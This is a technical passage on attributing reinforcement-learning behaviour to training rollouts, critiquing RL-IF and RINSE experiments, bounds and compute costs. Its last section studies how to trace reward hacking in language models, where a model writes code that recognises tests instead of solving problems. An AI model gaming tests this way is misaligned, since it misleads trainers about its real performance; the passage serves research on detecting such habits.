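**More rollouts** help only the linearised estimator. Training with larger buffers would produce a different policy, but an investigator who saved the policy from the start of each round can later sample extra rollouts from it just to estimate $B$. These give a better estimate of how an average update responds to the sampling policy. They do not reduce the linearisation bias, which depends on the batches the learner used.

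**Evolution strategies** avoid score functions for actions. They add random noise to the parameters, run training from there, and average the noise vectors weighted by the outcomes. This average estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the target. They need no sampling correction because each perturbed learner collects its own rollouts. In the bandit study, evolution strategies had lower variance than the unbiased estimator in at least one setting, and their variance grew more slowly with the length of training. In the gridworld, they learned quickly and then diverged.

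For attribution, one could perturb the policy at the start of a round, estimate the vector $u$ there, and use it to score all the previous round's records. This is difficult because the policy has so many parameters. If the cosine between a record's gradient and $u$ is 0.1, estimating that record's score to within 10% takes about 10,000 pairs of opposite perturbations, even if training adds no noise. Each pair needs two runs to the end of training. Persistent evolution strategies let each learner carry its perturbations from one short window to the next, which removes truncation bias when every window has its own loss. They don't shorten the runs when the target is measured only on the final policy, because every learner still has to reach the end.

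**Common random numbers** reduce the noise of a direct comparison. The changed and unchanged learners use the same random number for each action, so they choose differently only when the number falls in the narrow gap between their probabilities. With the logit 0.1 higher, the one-state policy picks the rewarded action with probability 0.2165 instead of 0.2. Measuring the difference to within 10% takes about 121,000 pulls per learner with independent draws and about 6,000 with shared ones. For a shift a tenth as large, the figures are about 12 million and 62,000. The advantage fades over time, because once a simulated car brakes in only one run, the two cars are in different places and the same random numbers no longer make their actions similar.

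**Differentiating the random choice itself** uses the same idea for infinitely small shifts. If the logit rises by a small amount $d$, the probability of the rewarded action rises by $0.16d$, so a fraction $0.2d$ of the rollouts that chose the other action would have switched. Each switch changes the rollout's policy gradient from 0 to 0.8. Giving each unrewarded rollout the value $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ and each rewarded one the value 0 yields the correct average of 0.128 with a standard deviation of 0.064. This takes 25 rollouts instead of 400. But the method requires the outcome of the other action, which the training log does not contain. A simulator that can return to an earlier state can supply it. A language model can too, by continuing from the same prefix, but this requires generating and scoring another response.

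### One run instead of a thousand

Noise is a bigger problem for attribution than for meta-learning. The bandit study averaged each meta-gradient over 1,000 parallel runs, which would reduce an error of 1.4 times the true value to about 4.5% of it. A meta-learner also takes thousands of such steps, and errors tend to cancel across steps. Someone tracing a habit of one trained policy has only one history and one continuation. The average final outcome worked well as a baseline in the two-round bandit, but it is unavailable here because computing it requires many continuations from the same history.

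Errors in attribution scores are also correlated across records. A backward pass estimates the sampling term once per round and adds it to the vector used to score every earlier record. An error in that vector therefore affects all earlier scores, and records with similar gradients get similar errors. Summing scores over a subset, as the LDS does, averages out independent errors but may not remove this shared one.

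Collecting new rollouts, where possible, removes the difficulty. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) makes this point for meta-gradients. If the adapted policy samples its own evaluation rollouts, the estimate of its gradient is unbiased without reweighting, whereas rollouts from the policy before adaptation would need a likelihood ratio, which adds variance. The equivalent for attribution is to restart training from a saved checkpoint with the occurrence's weight changed and let the changed learner sample its own rollouts. Repeating this many times gives an unbiased estimate of the recollection effect of that one change, but each further occurrence needs its own set of runs.

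## In experiments, does the shift in rollouts change the attribution?

Liu and colleagues tested RL-IF against reruns of this kind. They deleted training data, let the changed policy sample its own later rollouts, and compared the outcomes with scores from the full recursion and with scores that left out the sampling term $B$ and so estimated only the optimization effect.

### Deleting thousands of records

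The larger test trained two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, for two consecutive rounds of PPO with a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues computed the LDS with 100 subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times per subset, sampling fresh later rollouts in each run. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
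| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

The sampling term made no visible difference. Adding it also barely changed the ordinary correlations on the same data, from 0.179 to 0.180 on Ant and from 0.266 to 0.267 on HalfCheetah.

All these values are low. For two randomly chosen subsets, scores with an LDS of 0.2 identify the one with the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Exact unrolling reached an LDS of at least 0.96 in Ilyas and Engstrom's supervised experiments, where every run used the same starting parameters and data order.

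Noise in the retraining could explain much of the gap. If the scores were perfect and the measured effects still contained random error after averaging 32 runs, an LDS of 0.19 would mean that the error had a standard deviation about five times that of the real effects. Liu and colleagues do not report how noisy the measured effects were, but they could estimate this from their data by correlating averages from 16 of the runs with averages from the other 16. If that correlation were 0.5, even perfect scores could reach an LDS of only about 0.82. If the two halves hardly correlated at all, no method could do well on this test.

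The size of the deletions may also have lowered the LDS. Under the listed settings, each robot collected 512 steps in each of eight copies of its environment, or 4,096 records per round and 8,192 over two rounds. A subset of 4,096 records would be half of the data, and a linear estimate is least reliable for changes that large. It is also unclear how anyone could delete a particular second-round record, because the changed policy collects new records for that round. If a "sample" means one use of a record, the subsets are a much smaller share of the data, because training made 20 passes over each buffer.

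### What the equal scores mean

The two estimators could differ only slightly in this test. An occurrence in the second round has no sampling effect, so both give it the same score. For an occurrence in the first round, the sampling term enters only once, in the second round, so the test would barely show an effect that builds up slowly over many buffers. In the bandit with equal arms and a learning rate of 0.01, for example, replay keeps 99.5% of the influence after one later round but only 61% after 100.

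LDS is also insensitive to the simplest sampling effect, which scales all scores from a round by the same factor. In the one-parameter recursion with $A=0.9$ and $B=0.05$, the sampling term raises the shift that survives a round from 0.81 to 0.905. This increases every first-round score by about 12% without changing the ranking within that round. The LDS could change only because first-round scores count for slightly more relative to second-round scores. With many parameters, the sampling term can also reorder records, which the LDS could detect.

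More importantly, the comparison tests RL-IF's estimate of the sampling effect, not the effect itself. That estimate uses only each action's own score, and as printed, its formula can count part of the effect twice. If the estimate is poor, adding it to the scores could leave the LDS unchanged even when the true sampling effect is large. The scores leave more than 90% of the variation in the measured ranks unexplained, so there could be a large sampling effect that neither version captures.

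### Deleting single occurrences

Liu and colleagues also tested single deletions on FrozenLake, the grid-navigation game, again over two rounds and with fresh later rollouts. They used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects and computed the ordinary correlation between effects and scores:

- TracIn: 0.538 ± 0.165
- RL-IF, optimization effect only: 0.461 ± 0.161
- RL-IF, both effects: 0.687 ± 0.041

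The sampling term seems to help on FrozenLake, and Liu and colleagues present this as a case where it is worth keeping, but the evidence is weak. The full estimator beats the optimization-only one by 0.226, with a standard error of about 0.17 if the two results are independent. It beats TracIn by 0.149, with about the same standard error. These differences are 1.4 and 0.9 standard errors, and with three seeds, the number used elsewhere in the paper, a difference would have to be roughly three or four standard errors to be convincing. The seeds also varied widely, since a standard error of 0.161 over three seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.28.

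If all methods used the same seeds, the differences within each seed might be more consistent than this calculation suggests, but the published table doesn't report those differences. TracIn, which ignores every later update, also ranks above the optimization-only estimator in the table. Following the later updates on fixed data may not have helped in this game, but it seems more likely that the test is too noisy to rank the three methods.

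One reason to think so is a comparison on saved rollouts, where fresh sampling adds no noise. Using these rollouts, Liu and colleagues followed the effects of single deletions over one to five rounds. RL-IF agreed closely with the real effects, and its agreement, unlike TracIn's, declined only slowly with more rounds. The earlier workshop version, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, also reports a strong correlation with deletions on fixed buffers. These results support the optimization half of the recursion for up to five rounds. They don't test the sampling half, because the changed learner never collected its own data.

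The horizon over which an effect is measured also matters. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found that some records looked harmful over a short span but were helpful over a longer one. Local scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode. A test that spans two rounds may therefore get the sign of a record's long-run effect wrong, whichever estimator does better on it.

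### The bound on the sampling effect

Liu and colleagues also support the optimization-only estimator with their theorem on the relative gap, $e^\alpha H^\alpha-1$ after $H$ rounds. The proof compares the full recursion's matrix $C_t$ with its optimization part, $A_t=A_{t,M}\cdots A_{t,1}$, in a single round, then combines the rounds.

Let $G$ bound the length of a record's loss gradient, $\Lambda$ the curvature in any direction, and $L$ the average squared length of the sampling score. The sampling term in one step then has size at most $\eta G\sqrt L$. Each remaining step of the round can enlarge it by a factor of at most $1+\eta\Lambda$, so the $M$ contributions add up to at most $G\sqrt L\,\frac{(1+\eta\Lambda)^M-1}{\Lambda}$. The optimization factor can shrink a shift by at most $(1-\eta\Lambda)^M$, so $A_t$ has at least that size. Dividing the first quantity by the second limits the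 gap in one round, relative to the size of $A_t$:

$$\frac{\|C_t-A_t\|}{\|A_t\|}\le\rho_t=\frac{G\sqrt L}{\Lambda}\cdot\frac{(1+\eta_t\Lambda)^M-1}{(1-\eta_t\Lambda)^M}.$$

Over several rounds these relative gaps compound, and the total is at most $\prod_t(1+\rho_t)-1$ times the product of the sizes of the $A_t$. Everything now depends on how fast $\rho_t$ falls. The theorem assumes that the learning rate is $\eta_0/(Mh)$ in the $h$-th round after the occurrence, so that $\eta_0$ is the total learning rate of the first such round. Then $\rho_t\le\alpha/h$ with

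$$\alpha=\frac{G\sqrt L\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}.$$

The sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1H$ is at most $1+\ln H$, which turns the product into the bound $(eH)^\alpha-1$.

If $\alpha=0.1$, the bound after five rounds is 0.30, so the sampling effect remains a moderate correction. If $\alpha=1$, the bound is 12.6, and the theorem no longer rules out a sampling effect much larger than the optimization effect. The theorem therefore guarantees a small sampling effect only when $\alpha$ is small, and $\alpha$ depends on $G$, which nobody has measured.

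The falling learning rate does much to limit how the relative gap compounds. The table shows how a gap of 5% in the first round after the update compounds if it stays at 5% in every round and if it falls as one over the number of rounds.

| Later rounds | Gap of 5% in every round | Gap of 5%, then 2.5%, 1.7% and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 130 | 0.29 |

A trainer could keep the learning rate within the theorem's assumed limit for all occurrences by lowering it in proportion to one over the round number. But Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate for each environment, and trained the two robots for 500 rounds. With a constant rate, the compounded bound soon becomes too large to be useful. The true gap need not be large, because errors in different rounds can cancel and the bound doesn't account for that.

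The bound is also weak because it is relative to the product of the separate sizes of the $A_t$, which can be much larger than the size of their product. Suppose one round doubles a shift along the first of two directions and shrinks it to a tenth along the second, and the next round does the reverse. Together they shrink every shift to a fifth. Each matrix has size 2, however, so the bound on the sampling effect is relative to 4. A gap of 30% would then allow a sampling effect of 1.2, six times the actual optimization effect.

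### Do the robots meet the theorem's conditions?

Liu and colleagues measured some of these quantities, and their measurements show that the theorem on the relative gap does not apply on Ant. The theorem requires $\eta_0\Lambda<1$, where $\eta_0$ is the learning rate times the number of steps in the round, but on Ant $\eta_0\Lambda$ is at least 4.8. The theorem on the recursion's error does not apply there for the same reason.

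The one-round inequality needs only $\eta\Lambda<1$ in each step, so it holds on Ant, where $\eta\Lambda$ is 0.24. With 20 steps and the measured $\sqrt L=12.2$, it gives $\rho\approx90\,G$. Unless loss gradients are very small, this allows the sampling effect to be many times larger than the optimization effect in a single round. $\rho$ grows exponentially with the number of steps per round.

HalfCheetah and FrozenLake both have $\eta\Lambda = 0.0065$, so the theorem allows up to 153 steps per round in each. The paper doesn't list their minibatch sizes. With minibatches of 64 records, HalfCheetah would take 1,280 steps per round and FrozenLake 320, both over the limit. HalfCheetah would stay within the limit with minibatches of about 600 records or more.

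The theorem therefore can't explain why the two estimators agreed on Ant, and it explains the agreement on HalfCheetah only if the minibatches were large.

### The diagnostic ratio

To explain the difference between FrozenLake and the robots, Liu and colleagues compute the ratio $\eta\sqrt L/\Lambda$. It is about 18,000 times larger on FrozenLake than on Ant, which seems to fit the finding that the sampling term helped only on FrozenLake.

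The bound does not justify dividing by curvature. $\rho_t$ contains a factor of $1/\Lambda$, but for small steps $(1+\eta\Lambda)^M-1$ is about $M\eta\Lambda$, so the curvature cancels and leaves $\rho_t\approx MG\,\eta\sqrt L$. For larger steps, the bound loosens as curvature increases. The theorem therefore suggests a diagnostic that either omits $\Lambda$ or increases with it.

Comparing the terms within a single step gives another reason to divide by curvature. The sampling term has size up to $\eta G\sqrt L$, and the curvature term in $A$ has size up to $\eta\Lambda$. Their ratio shows which changes the shift more, but the learning rate cancels, leaving $G\sqrt L/\Lambda$. The published ratio keeps the learning rate and divides by the curvature, so it matches neither argument. The next table compares the three, leaving out the unmeasured $G$ and the number of steps.

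| Environment | Published, $\eta\sqrt L/\Lambda$ | From the bound, $\eta\sqrt L$ | Sampling against curvature, $\sqrt L/\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.0092 | 0.012 | 1.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.000018 | 0.0012 | 0.18 |
| Ant | 0.0000005 | 0.0012 | 0.005 |

FrozenLake comes first in every column, so the qualitative result holds. But its lead over Ant shrinks from 18,000 times to 360 or 10 times, depending on the column, and the two robots have the same value in the middle column. If every minibatch held 64 records, the robots would take four times as many steps per round as FrozenLake, which would reduce its lead in that column to about 2.5 times. With only three environments, each of these diagnostics could fit by chance.

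The three environments differ in other ways that could matter as much. FrozenLake trained with plain SGD, which RL-IF assumes, while Ant and HalfCheetah trained with Adam. If a parameter's gradient is steady at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.0001, SGD moves the parameter by 0.000001 per step and Adam moves it by about 0.0001. A recursion that treats the learning rate as an SGD step size would then give the sampling term a hundredth of the weight it should have. The term might look negligible on Ant and HalfCheetah partly because the recursion describes the wrong optimizer. Liu and colleagues do not test whether this affects the comparison. FrozenLake also had no KL penalty, and its test used single deletions instead of subsets.

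### Evidence from other groups

No group other than RL-IF's seems to have published a replication of these tests, but two other papers compare replayed training with training on fresh data.

The closer of the two concerns imitation learning, in which a robot copies human corrections instead of following rewards. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot that three scripted users corrected in turn, each over four sessions. They then removed one user and retrained the robot in two ways. In replay, they trained it on the other users' logged corrections in their original order. In a full rerun, the other users gave new corrections to a robot that the removed user had never corrected. They measured how differently the two robots acted and divided that by the typical difference between reruns that differed only in their training seed.

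When users corrected the robot by taking control of it, the result was 0.91 on one task and 0.90 on the other, so replay came as close to the rerun as random variation allows. When users only nudged the robot's action, moving it 30% of the way towards their preferred action, the results were 1.50 and 1.69, and the replayed robot kept too many of the removed user's habits. Pathak and Krishna explain that a nudged correction still contains 70% of the robot's own action, which the removed user had helped to shape.

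On-policy reinforcement learning is more like nudging than taking control, because the policy chooses every recorded action itself. The comparison is loose, since a reward can discourage a habit the policy shows, while imitation reinforces whatever is in the record. Still, the experiment with small neural networks shows that whether replay is good enough can depend on how much of the learner's own behaviour is in its later data.

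The other paper raises doubts about long horizons. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved all the rollouts from a run that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. They then restarted from the same base model and applied the same updates to the saved rollouts. They deleted nothing, so only numerical differences and randomness in training could separate the two runs. The replayed model improved at first, but by step 100 it solved almost none of the test problems. When they used importance weights to correct for the difference between the two policies, the replay stayed on course until about step 600 of 1,000, when its performance dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

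Sheng and colleagues trace the instability to the reward baseline. The baseline's contribution averages to zero only when a policy trains on its own samples. On samples from a slightly different policy, subtracting the baseline pushes the learner away from everything that policy generated, and the push gets stronger as the two policies diverge.

Sheng and colleagues did not study attribution, but deleting an occurrence also creates a small difference between two runs. Over hundreds of updates, a replayed run without that occurrence might collapse for reasons that have little to do with it. In that case, the optimization effect alone would be a poor guide to what happens when the policy generates its own rollouts. A KL penalty towards the policy that generated the rollouts counteracts the push, so Ant and HalfCheetah, which both trained with one, may have been less affected. But under replay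 the penalty also makes a shift fade too soon, so a stable replay can still be inaccurate.

Better training results are even less direct evidence. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a version of PPO that drops rollouts with poor attribution scores and outperformed standard PPO on several kinds of reasoning tasks. But scores can improve training just by removing bad rollouts, even if they don't predict what would have happened without those rollouts.

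### How far the optimization-only result extends

RL-IF's sampling term added nothing measurable when ranking subsets of records from two simulated robots over two rounds of PPO with a KL penalty, so the experiments justify leaving it out in that narrow setting. A user who plans to retrain on saved rollouts has a stronger reason to leave it out, because the scores then need to predict the result of retraining with the rollouts held fixed. The tests on fixed rollouts support the optimization-only scores for up to five rounds.

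The result does not extend to the car that acquired a habit over forty rounds, because no published comparison of the two estimators lets the changed policy collect more than one new buffer. None uses GRPO or a language model either. The size of the true sampling effect is also unknown, even on Ant and HalfCheetah.

The sampling effect could be measured without an estimator by deleting the same records twice, retraining once on the saved buffers and once with fresh rollouts, and averaging each over many runs. The fresh runs need their own baseline, the average of runs that also resample but delete nothing. The difference between the two deletion effects is the sampling effect, up to noise and the nonlinearity of a finite deletion. Repeating this for spans of two, five and twenty rounds would show whether the sampling effect builds up as it does in the bandit. Liu and colleagues ran both kinds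 of retraining but did not report them side by side for the same deletions.

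## What does the computation cost, and has it been done on language models?

Measuring influence by retraining takes a lot of computation even for very small systems. *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (Li, Li et al., 2025) estimated how much each of 50 rollouts contributed to a controller with two state variables. It drew 2,500 permutation samples, which add rollouts to the training set in random order, and retrained for 50 steps at a time. To save time, it replaced 80% of the training runs with a single gradient step each. One backward pass scores every occurrence at once, so its computation is best compared with that of the training run it explains.

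### Counting one backward pass

Each gradient step of the original run requires one Hessian-vector product, and computing it also gives the influence scores with almost no extra computation. Let $u$ be the vector that the backward pass carries. A single forward sweep through the network that also tracks derivatives along $u$ gives $u\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta,x)$ for every record $x$ in the minibatch, without computing any record's gradient separately. Multiplying these values by $\eta/b$ gives the scores. Differentiating the average of the unscaled values with respect to $\theta$, with $u$ held fixed, gives $Hu$. The forward sweep and the differentiation each take about twice the computation of their ordinary versions, so one step of the backward pass should take two to three times as long as one step of training.

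The sampling term can be computed with less work than the algorithm that Liu and colleagues print, which multiplies by score functions at every gradient step. In a PPO round of 320 steps with 64 records each, that algorithm needs 20,480 score functions, as many as there were record gradients in training. The summed form derived earlier, in which each record's total influence weights its score function, is a single weighted gradient. It takes one pass over 2,048 records and adds only 3 to 5% to the computation for the Hessian-vector products. GRPO takes the same amount of computation, but the weight on each answer is the total influence of its group, because the answers' advantages depend on one another. With a single gradient step per round, the sampling term adds a third to a half.

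The pass also needs the training states, which an investigator can store or recompute with REPLAY. Passes for several target functions can share the recomputed states if they run side by side.

### An estimate for a GRPO run

For language models, generating the rollouts often takes far longer than training on them. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* reports timings for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a batch size of 128 and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. One round of generation took 319.80 seconds on average, and one forward and backward pass took 35.91 seconds.

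The table below uses these timings to estimate the work for a GRPO run of 512 rounds with one gradient step per round. It assumes that a Hessian-vector product takes as long as three gradients and that the sampling term takes as long as one gradient. It also assumes that the trainer saved every rollout, and the model's state every 64 rounds, so going backward requires rerunning each stretch of training twice. Nobody has run this experiment, and the estimated hours apply only to that hardware setup.

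| Task | Estimated hours |
|---|---|
| Original run: generating rollouts | 45.5 |
| Original run: gradient steps | 5.1 |
| Backward pass: Hessian-vector products and scores | 15.3 |
| Backward pass: sampling term | 5.1 |
| Backward pass: recomputing states | 10.2 |
| Deleting one early occurrence and replaying the saved rollouts | 5.1 |
| Deleting one early occurrence and sampling fresh rollouts | 50.6 |

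Tracing one target through the whole run would take about 31 hours. That is 60% of the time the run itself takes, and it is shorter because the backward pass generates no text. Dropping the sampling term would cut the tracing time by a sixth. Tracing ten targets side by side would take about 214 hours.

Replaying the run without one response takes less time than the backward pass, so replay is the better choice for an investigator who cares about a single suspect response. The backward pass is better when there are many candidates, since it scores every response in all 512 rounds. Rerunning training with fresh rollouts takes much longer. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 reruns for each subset in their LDS test. Here, 32 reruns would take 67 days, and a baseline of unchanged reruns would take another 67.

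Storage is manageable if the investigator recomputes states instead of saving them all. One state of this model with Adam takes 18 gigabytes, so all 512 would take 9.2 terabytes, but the checkpoint scheme keeps about 24 states in storage at a time. Saved rollouts add only 34 gigabytes over the run, assuming a thousand full-length responses per round and eight bytes per token.

Accuracy limits the length of a trace more than computing time does. In the pretraining experiments by Lee and colleagues, exact scores predicted the effects of deletions well across 100 steps but not at all across 400. Tracing 100 rounds at a time would take about six hours per window, and the scores would be more likely to predict those effects.

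### What RINSE adds to a round

The only measured timings for tracing across rounds come from RINSE, a method by Liu and colleagues. RINSE scores the saved records from a window of up to five rounds by their optimization effect alone, with the window's last policy as the reference. It then discards a preset share of the harmful records and retrains on the rest. A window ends early if the average return falls from one round to the next.

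The table gives seconds per round on six control tasks. It also gives the rollouts and time that RINSE needed to match standard PPO's performance, as percentages of what PPO needed.

| Task | Training | Attribution | Filtered retraining | Added to a round | Rollouts needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 17.66 | 15.90 | 5.51 | 112% | 75% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 17.13 | 13.85 | 5.36 | 107% | 45% | 64% |
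| Hopper | 26.45 | 14.28 | 5.66 | 72% | 64% | 89% |
| BipedalWalker | 26.95 | 15.56 | 5.66 | 62% | 47% | 68% |
| LunarLander | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1.44 | 120% | 50% | 90% |
| FrozenLake | 3.20 | 3.07 | 2.87 | 128% | 54% | 116% |

Attribution took 0.54 to 0.96 times as long as training. This is less than expected from the operation count, probably because most of a training step on networks this small goes to overhead rather than arithmetic. The timings cover only the optimization effect, not the sampling term.

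Liu and colleagues report that RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts than PPO on average (the figure from their table is 43 to 44%). The time saved is less certain. The reported total times make RINSE 12% faster than PPO on average, but multiplying its relative time per round by its relative number of rollouts makes it about 12% slower. On Ant, a round took 2.12 times as long as under PPO and RINSE needed 75% of the rollouts, which should give about 1.6 times PPO's total time, but the reported figure is 1.03. The reported total is below this product on all six tasks. The gap would narrow if the totals also included work that both methods do every round, such as evaluating the policy, but Liu and colleagues don't explain it.

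In the same tests, the method of Hu and colleagues, which filters one round at a time with the gradient dot product, needed 68% of PPO's rollouts, while RINSE needed 56%. Following records through later updates therefore seems to help filtering. The benefit stopped growing at windows of four or five rounds, and the longest windows, of up to ten rounds, sometimes did slightly worse.

None of this is evidence about the sampling effect. RINSE's scores leave that effect out, and the retraining uses saved rollouts, so the rollouts can't change in response to the updated policy. The paper does not include a version of RINSE with the full estimator.

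The scores only approximate RINSE's own retraining. During retraining, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the retrained policy from the start of each round, but the recursion used to compute the scores centres the penalty on the original policy. The recursion therefore includes a pull towards the original run that the retraining lacks, which probably makes the effects of early records fade too soon.

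### The test on GPT-Neo

Liu and colleagues also ran RINSE on GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to make it less toxic. They trained it with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns small matrices that are added to them. If these matrices modify two weight matrices per layer, a common choice, LoRA trains about 5 million numbers, and storing the parameters and Adam averages for 64 steps takes about 4 gigabytes, instead of 2 terabytes for the full model.

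In each round, the model received 64 prompts of 10 to 15 tokens from a dataset of text likely to provoke toxic replies, and generated a 30-token continuation of each. The reward was a hate-speech classifier's raw score for "not hate". The learner then went through the 64 responses four times in minibatches of eight, for a total of 32 gradient steps. Training lasted 300 rounds. The attribution window covered two rounds, so RINSE followed each record through at most 63 later steps.

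Exact Hessian-vector products would have slowed this down, so Liu and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, computed from the records' gradients $g_x$. Its product with $u$ is $\frac1b\sum_x(g_x\cdot u)\,g_x$. The dot products are the same influence scores, so each backward step needs only one more weighted gradient. The same substitution gave the wrong sign in the earlier one-state example.

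For evaluation, the model continued 200 toxic Wikipedia comments, which were much longer than the training prompts, and a different classifier scored the continuations. RINSE was less toxic than standard training for most of the run. Each step took about 1.5 times as long, but RINSE reached a given level of toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as the single-round filter. These figures imply that it needed less than a quarter as many steps as standard training. At matched toxicity, its text was no worse than the baseline's on measures of fluency, variety and repetition.

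The comparison with the single-round filter is weaker than it looks because the newer test did not run that filter at its published setting. Liu and colleagues set the discard ratio to 10% for both methods. Hu and colleagues, using the same model, removed every record with a negative score, about half of the data. This halved the time spent on gradient steps, and they reported that training took about a quarter of the usual time. The two setups may differ in other ways, so one can't rank the methods from these figures.

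The experiment shows that tracing across two rounds is computationally feasible for a model of this size and that the scores are useful for choosing data. It includes no deletions or LDS for the language model, so the accuracy of the scores is unknown. It also doesn't test tracing over the longer run, since two rounds are less than 1% of the 300.

### Cheaper methods for language models

Other methods for language models avoid most of the computation by holding more of the training process fixed.

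*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents RFT-Inf, which aims to estimate how removing a training example would change the final training reward. It works backward through the optimization, but simplifies each pair of neighbouring steps with a first-order approximation. The resulting score measures how well an example's gradient lines up with the average gradient of all the examples. It includes neither curvature nor a term for changed rollouts. Tan and colleagues report consistently higher rewards and faster convergence.

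Comparing each example's gradient with the average is a reasonable way to choose data that will speed up training, but a poor way to find the source of an unusual habit. Suppose 95 of 100 examples have the gradient (0, 1) and five have (1, 0). The average is (0.05, 0.95), so the five score 0.05 and the others 0.95, even if the five taught the model the habit.

I-PPO, the method in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, uses only the current buffer and the current parameters. It computes the gradient of a supervised loss on a validation set of reasoning that people preferred, then scores each response by the dot product of that gradient with the response's PPO gradient. It drops responses with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, five models trained with I-PPO scored 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with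 PPO when each answer was chosen by majority vote, and 5.7 to 12.6 points higher on exact-match accuracy. Some of this gain may come from the validation set, since I-PPO uses good worked solutions during reinforcement learning and standard PPO does not.

CROPI, the method in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, scores prompts instead of responses. Before training, the initial model answers every prompt several times. CROPI later reuses those answers, weighted by the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the initial ones, to estimate how training on each prompt would now affect the policy. This avoids the slow step of generating new answers, but it only works while the policy stays close to the initial model. Each stage of training then uses the highest-scoring 10% of prompts. On the targeted tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.49% after 500 steps,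 while GRPO on all the data reached 69.42% after 1,000. The paper reports an overall speed-up of 2.66 times, counted in steps, which leaves out the time spent generating the initial answers.

All three methods score data by how the model processes them at one point, or by an average over training, so they do not link a habit that appears late in training to an early response. A single-round score has the same limitation.

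### Tracing a broad disposition

The quantities traced so far are narrow, such as return, toxicity or one driving action. Someone investigating a language model may care more about a broad disposition such as reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its trainers did not intend, for example by writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. None of the studies above follows such a disposition through many rounds of updates. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* comes closer to doing this, but its scores did about as well as gradient size alone.

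A disposition needs a target function that one can differentiate. Suppose a judge, either a person or another model, reads a response $y$ to a prompt $q$ and returns $D(q,y)=1$ for a hack and 0 otherwise. The rate of hacking is the average of $D$ over the policy's responses. The verdict has no derivative, but the score-function identity applies, just as it does to a reward. An investigator can sample $N$ responses from the final policy on prompts chosen to cover the disposition, have them judged, and use

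$$f(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(D(q_i,y_i)-\bar D\big)\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q_i),$$

where $\bar D$ is the average verdict. The gradient of $f$ at the final policy estimates the gradient of the hacking rate, and one backward pass then scores every occurrence. Hu and colleagues used a target of the same form for toxicity, with an advantage in place of the verdict.

Rare behaviours make this target noisy. If the policy hacks 2% of the time, 1,000 responses contain about 20 hacks, and those 20 largely determine the direction that the backward pass carries through the whole run. An alternative is to use a fixed set of response pairs, with one hacking and one honest response to each prompt, and take the difference in their log-probabilities. This has no sampling noise, but it only measures the policy's preference between those written examples, and the policy may hack in ways they don't cover.

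It also matters a great deal when in training one measures the target. Suppose a policy hacks with probability $p$, hacks earn 1 and honest answers earn 0, and the learner takes one plain policy-gradient step per round. Each step raises the logit of $p$ by $\eta p(1-p)$ on average, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the steps are small, an early shift in the logit grows and shrinks in proportion to this amount. As $p$ rises from 1% to 50%, which takes about 110 rounds at $\eta = 1$, the shift becomes 25 times as large. By the time $p$ reaches 99%, the shift is back to its original size and barely affects the hacking rate.

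An early occurrence that raised the logit by 0.001 raises the hacking rate by about 0.6 percentage points when measured at the halfway point, but by 0.001 percentage points when measured at the end. Both figures are correct, but only the first shows that the early occurrence made the habit spread sooner. An investigator should therefore trace back from a checkpoint where the behaviour was still spreading, which also shortens the backward pass.

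The sampling effect could matter much more here than it did on the simulated robots. As in the earlier one-state example, all of the 25-fold growth comes from the sampling effect if the learner uses log-probabilities with an exact baseline, and from the optimization effect if the loss contains PPO's ratio. For long responses, replay would miss part of the growth even with the ratio.

Checking the scores would also require fresh responses, because the target $f$ uses fixed responses and is only accurate near the final policy. After deleting a group of records, the investigator should sample new responses to the prompts from the changed policy and have the judge count the hacks. A sensible first test would delete the rewarded hacks from a few early rounds and compare the result with deleting the same number of other responses whose gradients were just as large.
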